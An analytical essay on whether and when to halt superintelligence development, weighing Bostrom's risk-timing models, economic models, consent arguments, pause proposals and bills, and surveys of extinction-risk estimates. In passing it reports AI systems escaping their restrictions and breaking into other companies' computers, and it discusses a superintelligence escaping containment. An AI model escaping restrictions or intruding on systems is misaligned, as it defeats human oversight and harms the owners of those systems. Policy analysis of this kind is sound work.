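where r is the rate at which the risk is falling. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch once it is below about 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, they should hold out for 3.4%, because waiting buys so much more safety. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%.

The tolerance p* therefore depends on how much good a delay does, whereas in the simple rule it was a fixed number. Delays are longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

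Bostrom then gives distant years less weight, which reduces the value of living for centuries. With a 3% yearly discount, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%. He also allows for risk aversion, pointing out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. The table gives the best delay in each version if the risk falls by 10% a year.

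| Version of the model | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| With 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

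Someone who puts the risk at 50% could use Bostrom's own model to argue for a pause of seven to eleven years. But the pause would end while the danger was still very large. In the risk-averse version, they would launch once the risk had fallen to about 21%.

One of the model's simplifications makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies that 200 million of the world's 8 billion people will die in the next year. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. It is lower because most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now.

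Using the real death rate instead of the model's can change the answer. Suppose the risk is 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, and a year of safety research would cut it to 9%. Waiting a year would then prevent 80 million expected deaths from AI. But in the model, 180 million people whom an immediate launch would have saved would die during that year (nine-tenths of the 200 million), so people should launch at once. With the real death rate, about 56 million would die, so people should wait. They should keep waiting for about four years, until the risk is down to 6% or 7%.

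Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to build superintelligence quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the actual system to study, and then to slow down as they run out of easier problems. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk, now 50%, falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for the year after. The best plan in that scenario is to pause for 1.3 years between building the system and deploying it widely. If people could also choose how fast to get there, the best plan would be to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years.

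Developers would build the dangerous system before pausing, so this isn't the halt that campaigners mean. If Yudkowsky is right that developers get only one try with a system capable of killing everyone, the pause might begin after the most dangerous moment had passed, or after the system had escaped. Bostrom's plan works only if researchers can contain a superintelligence while they study it. The rates of progress are also assumptions, not measurements.

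The case for hurrying also weakens if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that everyone expects to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for much safer AI, since most people alive today would still be alive to benefit. This gives anyone who wants a halt a reason to fund anti-aging research. Bostrom treats the scenario as a variation on his main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

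### Counting money instead of years

Jones (2024), an economist, asks in *The AI Dilemma* when people should continue with an AI that makes them much richer but might wipe them out. In the version that the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, AI brings very fast growth and a 1% chance each year of ending the world.

How much risk is worth accepting depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra money declines as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Jones finds that, on this assumption, the gains from AI can be worth a 1 in 3 chance of extinction, which a 1% yearly risk would reach in about 40 years. Economists measure the decline with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When Jones raises it to 2 or more, the risk worth accepting becomes much smaller.

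In a simplified example with a coefficient of 2, wellbeing is 1 − 1/C, where C is a person's consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. Somebody at ten times subsistence has a wellbeing of 0.9, and unlimited wealth could raise it only to 1. That person should therefore refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of immediate death, whatever the prize. At a hundred times subsistence, the most acceptable risk is 1%. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a large enough fortune can justify almost any risk.

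Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply this reasoning to an AI takeover that would either kill everyone immediately or raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, the highest risk worth taking is 45% if the coefficient is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. They prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behavior put the coefficient above 1. At 1.5, they would reject Hubinger's 10% risk, and even a 1% risk.

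They also calculate that society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This result comes from the version with logarithmic utility, in which a planner would accept a risk of up to 45%. The two results are compatible because the 45% comes from comparing risky AI with no AI, and the 87.5% from comparing risky AI with safe AI. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30% a year, people who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would live as well as they would have about seven years earlier without giving anything up. The 87.5% figure is a strong reason to spend far more on safety, but not by itself a reason for a halt.

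The 0.28% figure also depends heavily on how far above subsistence people live now, because the model assigns a value of zero both to being dead and to living at bare subsistence. The published results imply that average consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as it would be if people consumed $47,000 a year and could subsist on $1 a year. If people instead live at 100 times subsistence, the same formula gives a tolerance of about 6%, which is still below 10% but more than twenty times the published figure.

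Growiec and Prettner's conclusion differs so much from Bostrom's partly because they measure the benefit of AI in money. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but another healthy decade might be almost as good as the last one. Their main calculation leaves out any increase in lifespan from AI, and they acknowledge that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk in Jones's model is also much higher once AI can reduce deaths.

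The two models also assume different futures without AI. In Bostrom's, everyone alive now will die anyway, so turning down superintelligence preserves only about 40 years of life per person. In Growiec and Prettner's, society continues without AI and grows slowly richer indefinitely. Extinction would destroy that future too, so the same gamble risks much more. Bostrom's comparison with surgery suits an individual patient better than a society, because a society can outlive its members.

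### People not yet born

When a patient dies in surgery, other people can still have children, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. For this reason, Growiec and Prettner suggest that individuals can reasonably take more risk with their own lives than humanity should take with its survival.

Counting those future people changes Bostrom's result. With his own earlier estimate of 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million saves an expected 100 million lives, more than the 62 million people who would die during a year's delay. On this view, a delay of decades could be worthwhile if it lowered the total risk of extinction. Including other dangers to humanity can make some risk acceptable again, and Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

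Someone can reject the idea that possible people have a claim to exist and still find Bostrom's calculation too narrow. Many living people want humanity to continue, just as they want their children to be happy, and extinction would defeat that wish. Bostrom does consider concern for others, arguing that grandparents might favour a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents', so the effects roughly cancel. But this argument covers only relatives and friends who are already alive. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis leaves this preference out.

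He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of a thousand years, they would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question bizarre. That is a guess, and sick people might answer differently from healthy ones. Still, if the case for launching rests on people's own interests, it should matter whether they would recognise those interests as theirs.

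### Who gains and who decides

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old or sick people have less time to wait, and poor or unhappy people have less to lose, so they should usually prefer an earlier date than young and comfortable people. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the best date forward.

That argument assumes that the worst-off would get the treatments. Suppose instead that only one person in ten received the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40. The average would be 176 years, so under the model launching would still be worthwhile at any risk below 77%. Yet nine people in ten would face a risk of up to 77% of dying immediately and gain no years at all. Because the model uses the average, it greatly understates the importance of promises about who will get the treatments.

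A reader of the paper found a harsher version of the problem in a footnote, where Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. The model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest their 1,400 years. Almost everybody would call the second plan monstrous. The reader added that the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

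Bostrom replied that running a lottery to kill people may be different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He also said that some people object to unequal outcomes, not only to unequal chances. Both points are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy isn't all that matters. If how people die and how others share the benefits can outweigh extra years of life, then the lack of anyone's permission can too.

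Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent, an omission he calls shockingly elitist. He thinks consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum, though he doesn't ask for unanimity.

He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular set of assumptions. Bostrom does state plainly that the analysis doesn't support any policy on its own. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the right analogy, and he ends with a slogan about moving quickly, which a busy policymaker would probably remember more than the caveat.

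The surgery analogy has another gap, because the model includes only death and success. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. Other readers pointed out that it might leave people alive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude to an AI or to whoever controls it. Such an outcome would lower the tolerable chance of misalignment, and medicine that could keep people alive for 1,400 years would prolong their suffering.

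### What the model does to the arguments for a halt

Bostrom's model can support the argument for halting AI because catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky puts the risk at over 98%, which is above the model's 97% limit for launching now. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone who starts from 95% or 99% should wait about 16 years, and someone who starts from 50% should wait more than nine.

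But the model supports a pause far better than a ban. The 16-year pause ends when the risk is still about 19%, which few people who want a halt would regard as safe. Oddly, the basic version also implies that anyone who thinks the risk is 95% and that research can't reduce it should want superintelligence immediately. A 5% chance of 1,400 years of life averages 70 years, more than the 40 expected without superintelligence. Yampolskiy is an exception only because his estimate of 99.99% is so close to certainty. But with a 3% discount rate, even a 50% risk that never falls is enough to rule out a launch.

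The safety-standard argument does much worse. An estimated risk of 10% is far below every limit in the basic model, and using real death rates would add only a few years' wait. Bostrom's reasoning doesn't support waiting until the risk falls to one in ten thousand, the nuclear-industry standard used in B. So many people die each day that waiting that long would be worthwhile in his timing model only if safety research halved the risk about once a day.

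B can answer that Bostrom has chosen the wrong model. Bostrom argues that humanity, unlike the passengers of a grounded aircraft, has no safe home to stay in. Growiec and Prettner's society does have one, and with their preferred coefficient it would refuse a 10% risk even if it started from 100 times subsistence. So the safety-standard argument fails if superintelligence would mainly save people who would otherwise soon die, but holds if it would mainly make an already prosperous world richer. A supporter therefore has to address how much longer AI would let people live, which comparisons with aircraft and reactors leave out.

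The zero-tolerance argument can't be made within Bostrom's model, which assumes that enough extra years can make up for some chance that everyone dies. A gain of 1,400 years instead of 60 won't persuade someone who thinks no benefit could make up for that chance. Someone who would accept only a negligible risk might allow the trade in principle but count future generations, which makes the risk they would tolerate tiny.

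People who object to the lack of consent don't need to dispute any of the figures, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even to lengthen the patient's life. Bostrom's best answer would be that an 85-year-old with a failing heart didn't consent to waiting nine years for a safer launch either.

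## What letters, campaigns and bills actually rely on

Most published calls for a halt don't specify which of these arguments they rely on. They rarely include a probability of extinction (p) and almost never a maximum acceptable probability (p*), so readers can't apply the rule p > p* directly. But they usually include a resumption condition, which must be met before developers may start building stronger AI again.

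The condition a proposal sets for allowing development is better evidence than its supporters' rhetoric of how much risk they would tolerate, because it describes when they would let development go on. A campaigner may talk as if no risk were acceptable and still offer to let development restart once most scientists are satisfied.

Some well-known texts have no condition either. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which MIRI quotes, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but it includes no probability and no call to stop anything.

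### Probabilities, where there are any

MIRI comes closest to relying on likelihood alone. Its researchers believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In the May 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher see "a high likelihood of catastrophe" on the current path, but their catastrophes include a war between great powers and a lasting dictatorship as well as extinction, so the phrase doesn't give a probability for extinction itself.

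The campaign group PauseAI relies on other people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Its *FAQ* reports that estimates from AI safety researchers range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%, while those from AI researchers in general have a mean of 14% and a median of 5%. The group warns that both sets of estimates may be biased, since people who fear AI go into safety work and people who expect good things from AI go into building it. It then asks whether readers would board a new aircraft if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing.

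That comparison uses the mean, which a minority of very high answers pulls up. At least half of the researchers said 5% or less. Few people would board at a 5% risk either, so the argument still holds, but it depends on how much risk is acceptable rather than on catastrophe being likely. PauseAI also thinks that current models don't threaten humanity's existence and that most of the next ones probably won't either.

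The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, now has more than 71,000 signatures. It doesn't give a probability of extinction, and its preamble lists concerns about jobs, freedom, dignity and national security before "even potential human extinction". Someone who thinks extinction is far less than 1% likely could still sign it.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers see "a real risk" that AI will improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They don't mention extinction or put a figure on the risk.

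Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no estimate of the danger. When they announced the bill, Casar said only that superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office.

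Dario Amodei opposes a general pause and dislikes the question of how likely catastrophe is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls people who imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Yudkowsky also complains that p(doom), as a bare number, leaves out what people do, but he supports a halt.

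### What would have to happen before a restart

PauseAI wants governments to ban more powerful general AI until people know how to build "provably safe" systems and keep them under democratic control. If "provably" means a mathematical proof, this condition would allow almost no risk. To prove that a system will never cause a catastrophe, people would have to define exactly what counts as a catastrophe, then model how the world would respond to everything the system might do. Even then, the proof wouldn't cover an altered copy made by someone who stole the system.

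But when people say that a company has proved a drug safe, they mean that trials found the remaining risk small enough. Joseph Miller, a PauseAI member, would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per model, so he must either read the condition in this looser way or disagree with it.

The Future of Life Institute's signers want no superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Consensus depends on how many scientists agree, not on how small the risk is. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the other ten put it at 30%. Many people would call that a broad consensus that superintelligence is fairly safe, but the average estimate would be about 3%, which is 300 times what B, the imaginary supporter of the safety-standard argument, would accept.

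The signers also require "strong public buy-in", which is a version of the any-chance-is-too-much argument based on consent. Both conditions have to hold, so the public could refuse a system that every scientist thought safe, and public support wouldn't be enough to allow a dangerous one. PauseAI's democratic control goes further than buy-in, which is approval before anyone builds the system, because it lets voters change their minds afterwards. That is possible only if people can still correct the system.

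Barnett and Scher want a halt until AI researchers have "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", which they think might take decades. Justified confidence is less than certainty, although "without catastrophic risk" sounds like zero. Their ratings of four possible futures also suggest that they would accept some risk. They prefer the future with a global halt, though they rate its risk as low for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium for bad values or institutions becoming permanent. They call the risk in the other three unacceptable, but ratings of "low", "medium" and "high" can't be converted into a p*.

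Before any halt, they want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and chip monitoring that would let the world stop AI development when it decided to. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* make a similar request. They want the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development, which Fortune (2026) described as tools to use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". So people who expect extinction and people who run AI companies agree on a first step, though they may disagree about what should follow.

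MIRI's later draft of an international agreement, also from 2025, would keep restrictions in place until development could go ahead without catastrophic risks. Like the agenda, it doesn't specify how small a risk must be to count as no risk.

Sanders and Casar's bill contains a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, and that it would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

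The bill doesn't require any safety result before the pause ends. A government that liked AI could end the pause within months by hiring quickly and writing lax rules, while one that disliked AI could keep it going for years by leaving posts empty. The department would also decide how much risk to allow, since companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

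In March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) had already proposed a condition of this kind. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers.

| Proposal | Probability given | Tolerance stated | What must happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, May 2025 | "High likelihood" of catastrophe | None | Justified confidence that progress carries no catastrophic risk |
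| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | None | None | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| MIRI's draft agreement, late 2025 | Cites both near-certainty and about 10% | None | Development can go ahead without catastrophic risks |
| PauseAI, current demand | 2% to 97% among safety researchers | None | Provably safe AI under democratic control |
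| Sanders and Casar, ban on superintelligence, September 2026 | None | None | Nothing, because the ban is permanent |
| Sanders and Casar, pause on advanced AI, September 2026 | None | None | A new department is running and has set rules |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None, only "a real risk" of losing control | None | No halt requested |
| Amodei, November 2026 | None | None, but "very small" risks are the aim | No general halt proposed |

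Suppose researchers everywhere agreed that the first superintelligence would carry a 1% risk of extinction. PauseAI and MIRI would presumably keep the halt, since a system with that risk is neither provably safe nor free of catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's signers would probably split, because scientists could agree on the 1% and still disagree about whether to call it safe. Sanders and Casar's pause might already have ended, but their ban on superintelligence would remain even if the agreed risk were one in a billion.

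As written, only the permanent ban matches literal zero tolerance, but a future Congress could repeal it for any reason.

The ban also goes further than the reason Sanders gives for it. He wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", but the bill's definition of superintelligence covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, whether or not people can control it. This might be deliberate, because inspectors can test what a system can do more easily than whether it will stay under control, and because a controllable superintelligence would still give its owners enormous power.

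The definition also sets a lower bar than the usual idea of superintelligence, and the bill covers systems below even that bar. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points out that the bill forbids anyone to develop or possess a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the ban may cover existing systems. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to remove some of these traits and keep the rest of the model. Still, Manson's objection to precaution applies to "could lead to", because the phrase specifies no probability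 and almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop", though that promise covers only one company. His position reverses PauseAI's burden of proof, which would keep development stopped until somebody showed that it was safe. So as long as nobody knows whether AI can be built safely, Amodei would continue development and PauseAI would halt it.

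He does want slower development. His plan has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A fixed wait is easy to check, but it ends even if researchers have learned nothing.

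In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he gives no figure for the risk before or after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because Amodei's case against a pause depends heavily on that belief.

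### One bill and several arguments

Supporters of a halt don't need to agree on how likely catastrophe is. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes two AI company employees who endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act for different reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

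Scholz argues that catastrophe is likely, so the reason he gave would no longer apply if he came to think it improbable. Cerón Uribe's would still apply, because he objects to the gamble itself and doesn't say which outcome is more likely.

Casar relies mostly on ordinary safety standards. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". He also complained that the average food truck faces more regulation than cutting-edge AI. Food trucks need licences even though nobody thinks they are likely to cause a catastrophe, so this argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. But it supports licensing more directly than a permanent ban, since food trucks with a licence are allowed to operate.

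Sanders uses more than one argument. He says that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, an analogy in which the crash is certain unless somebody acts. He argues from consent when he says that the future of humanity can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and that people throughout the world must decide it. He also told reporters that he feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as well as damage to democracy and the financial system. These harms wouldn't have to kill everyone, so a person could support his bill even if they put the chance of extinction at zero.

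His office's announcement also makes an argument that relies on neither p nor p*. It describes recent cases in which AI systems escaped their restrictions and broke into other companies' computers. It then notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all promised to stop or pause development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and accuses the companies of continuing to race anyway. Sanders and Casar say their bill would hold the companies to those promises.

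This argument is clever because it relies on a limit the companies set themselves, which they can't easily call extreme. But it needs evidence that the companies have exceeded their own limits, and the incidents don't quite show that. When a model escapes a test, the problem may be a bad test, a bad model or safeguards that nobody could make adequate, and only the last clearly calls for stopping all development.

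### Different arguments for different audiences

Barnett and Scher expect superintelligence to escape human control by default. They wrote their agenda partly for American national security officials, many of whom may not expect that, so they added that even readers who doubt the alignment problem have reasons to want an Off Switch, because governments could also use it against terrorism and international instability.

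MIRI's draft agreement makes a similar concession. It cites the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but notes that many experts put the chance of extinction closer to 10%, and asks how governments should respond even to that risk.

Soares did the same in July 2026. In a reply to *Pacing the Frontier* that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has "a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization". If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he said, it would be closed immediately. Soares holds the higher estimate, but his bridge argument works just as well with the lower one. It is also consistent with his 2022 remark that treating safety as infinitely important is nonsense. A town can close a bridge because of a 2% risk of collapse without giving safety infinite weight, provided people have another way across.

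MIRI can consistently argue that catastrophe is likely and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be too much. Nobody at MIRI claims to believe the 10% figure, which is assumed only for the sake of argument. In the same way, a lawyer can argue that her client wasn't there and also that the act was legal.

Geoffrey Hinton's case is harder because he has given two different numbers. MIRI quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next 20 years. In a Q&A in April 2024, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. He may have chosen the lower figure to allow for colleagues who worry less, which is reasonable for an adviser. But an official who heard only the 10% would not know what Hinton personally believed, and somebody with a tolerance of 33%, like the imaginary D, would decide differently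 depending on which number they heard.

Casar has narrowed his demand rather than changed his claim about the odds of catastrophe. According to Reason, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in November 2026 and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on that alone might win some Republican votes. A narrower ban is easier to defend at a given level of risk because it gives up fewer of AI's benefits.

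Vague wording can also hold a coalition together. *Pacing the Frontier* does not spell out the full danger, and Mowshowitz thinks this was right because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of it. Soares objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" could mean either dealing with models that hack other companies today or preventing machines from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate.

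The signers' comments suggest that people with very different views on a pause could sign the letter. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed a stop and promised to fight any permanent pause. The 1,224 signatures are therefore good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence of how many would use it, or at what level of risk.

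The Future of Life Institute built an even broader coalition. Its announcement of the statement on superintelligence lists economic displacement first, then threats to civil liberties and national security, and finally "even the possibility of human extinction". The institute also complains that companies lack "broad public consent". A trade unionist worried about jobs and a researcher worried about extinction can both sign in good faith, because signers only have to agree on the demand, whatever their reasons for it.

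The coalition is more likely to break up over when to end a halt than over whether to begin one. If a minister puts the risk at 10%, a campaigner puts it at 95%, and both would tolerate 2%, they both want a halt. If alignment research then leads each of them to cut their estimate by nine-tenths, the minister is at 1% and wants to restart, while the campaigner is at 9.5% and doesn't. The trade unionist may not care about either figure. If the condition for resuming development doesn't specify either a level of risk or a way to measure it, the coalition postpones this argument until after the halt has begun.

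### What polls can show

Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the Future of Life Institute's own polling found 64% agreement with its position and 5% support for the status quo. A campaign's own poll deserves some caution, but a 59-point gap is too large to be sampling error.

Agreement with a demand like this one doesn't show how much risk a respondent would accept, or why they agree. Someone who wants no superintelligence until it is safe might consider a risk of one in ten safe, or one in a million, or only zero. They might think catastrophe likely, resent the companies' power, or fear for their job. Polls that ask how worried people are about AI have the same limitation, because a person can be very worried about a risk and still think it worth taking, as many patients do before an operation.

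A pollster could test which argument the public accepts by telling one group that experts put the chance of extinction over the next 20 years at 10%, a second group 1% and a third 0.01%, while describing the same possible benefits to all three. If support for a halt fell steeply from group to group, most supporters would be weighing the size of the risk. If it hardly fell, they might be relying on something closer to zero tolerance, or on the objection that people haven't consented to the risk. The pollster could also ask supporters whether they would change their minds if a fair worldwide vote approved the risk, which should matter to someone who objects only to the lack of consent.

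Even then, equal support at 1% and at 0.01% might mean either that respondents reject any risk of extinction or only that both numbers sounded small to them, since many people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart.

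## Whether the probability can be known well enough

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, believes there is about a 50% chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he writes that he is "not claiming precision" and uses the figure to convey that several basic disagreements about AI remain open. He wants a pause now because he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. Some critics of p(doom) estimates agree that these questions are open but conclude that nobody should base policy on the estimates.

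### The current estimates

Other people who work on AI give figures above and far below Irving's. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hinton gave his estimate of 10–20% in August 2026. LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess, though Axios quotes him saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

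The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, and researchers still used it as a benchmark in November 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the survey's question about the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with a good record of predicting world events). In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental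 and physical work.

| Who | When | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | September 2026 | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies | No deadline, but depends on actions in the next 2 to 10 years | About 50% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Everyone dies | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Nanda | September 2026 | Extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
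| Hinton | August 2026 | Extinction | None reported | 10–20% |
| Amodei | By 2025 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None reported | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None reported | 20% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, with rapid progress | Median 10% |
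| The same experts | May–June 2026 | The same | By 2100, with slow progress | Median 2% |
| LeCun | By September 2026 | Doom | None reported | No figure, but very low |

Only Williams and Hubinger specify both extinction and a deadline. Bengio's wording comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also quotes Amodei's figure.

### How much of the spread comes from the questions

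The institute's results show how much an estimate can depend on the question. With slow progress, the experts' median was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, although the same panel was judging the same outcome.

Estimates also depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity from all causes together. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In both groups, the figure for extinction was less than a third of the figure for catastrophe. These forecasts are old, but they show why a forecast of mass death should not be read as a forecast of extinction.

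Some "catastrophes" are far smaller still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about outcomes such as $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, which is one in 8,000 people alive. The experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe within five years. Axios included a chart of these results, with 21.5% at the top, in its article about how AI could kill everyone, where a hurried reader could easily mistake them for odds of extinction.

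The experts' answers were also lower if governments and companies took practical precautions, with only five of the 24 risks staying above 10%. Williams gives 70% on the assumption that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. Either number could appear in the news as his p(doom), but the one to use in the rule p > p* is 70%.

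Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before the talks began, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. The question closely followed one that AI researchers had answered in 2023, except that it asked about "unimpeded" AI development. The researcher survey may also have drawn a more worried group than average. About 20,000 people were invited and 2,778, or roughly 14%, took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of "AI-doomers", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others refused for the same reason, the published figures are too high.

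Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of more than 4,200 AI researchers polled in 2024 saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. This doesn't necessarily contradict surveys with more pessimistic results, because a researcher could see more benefits than risks and still think extinction 5% likely.

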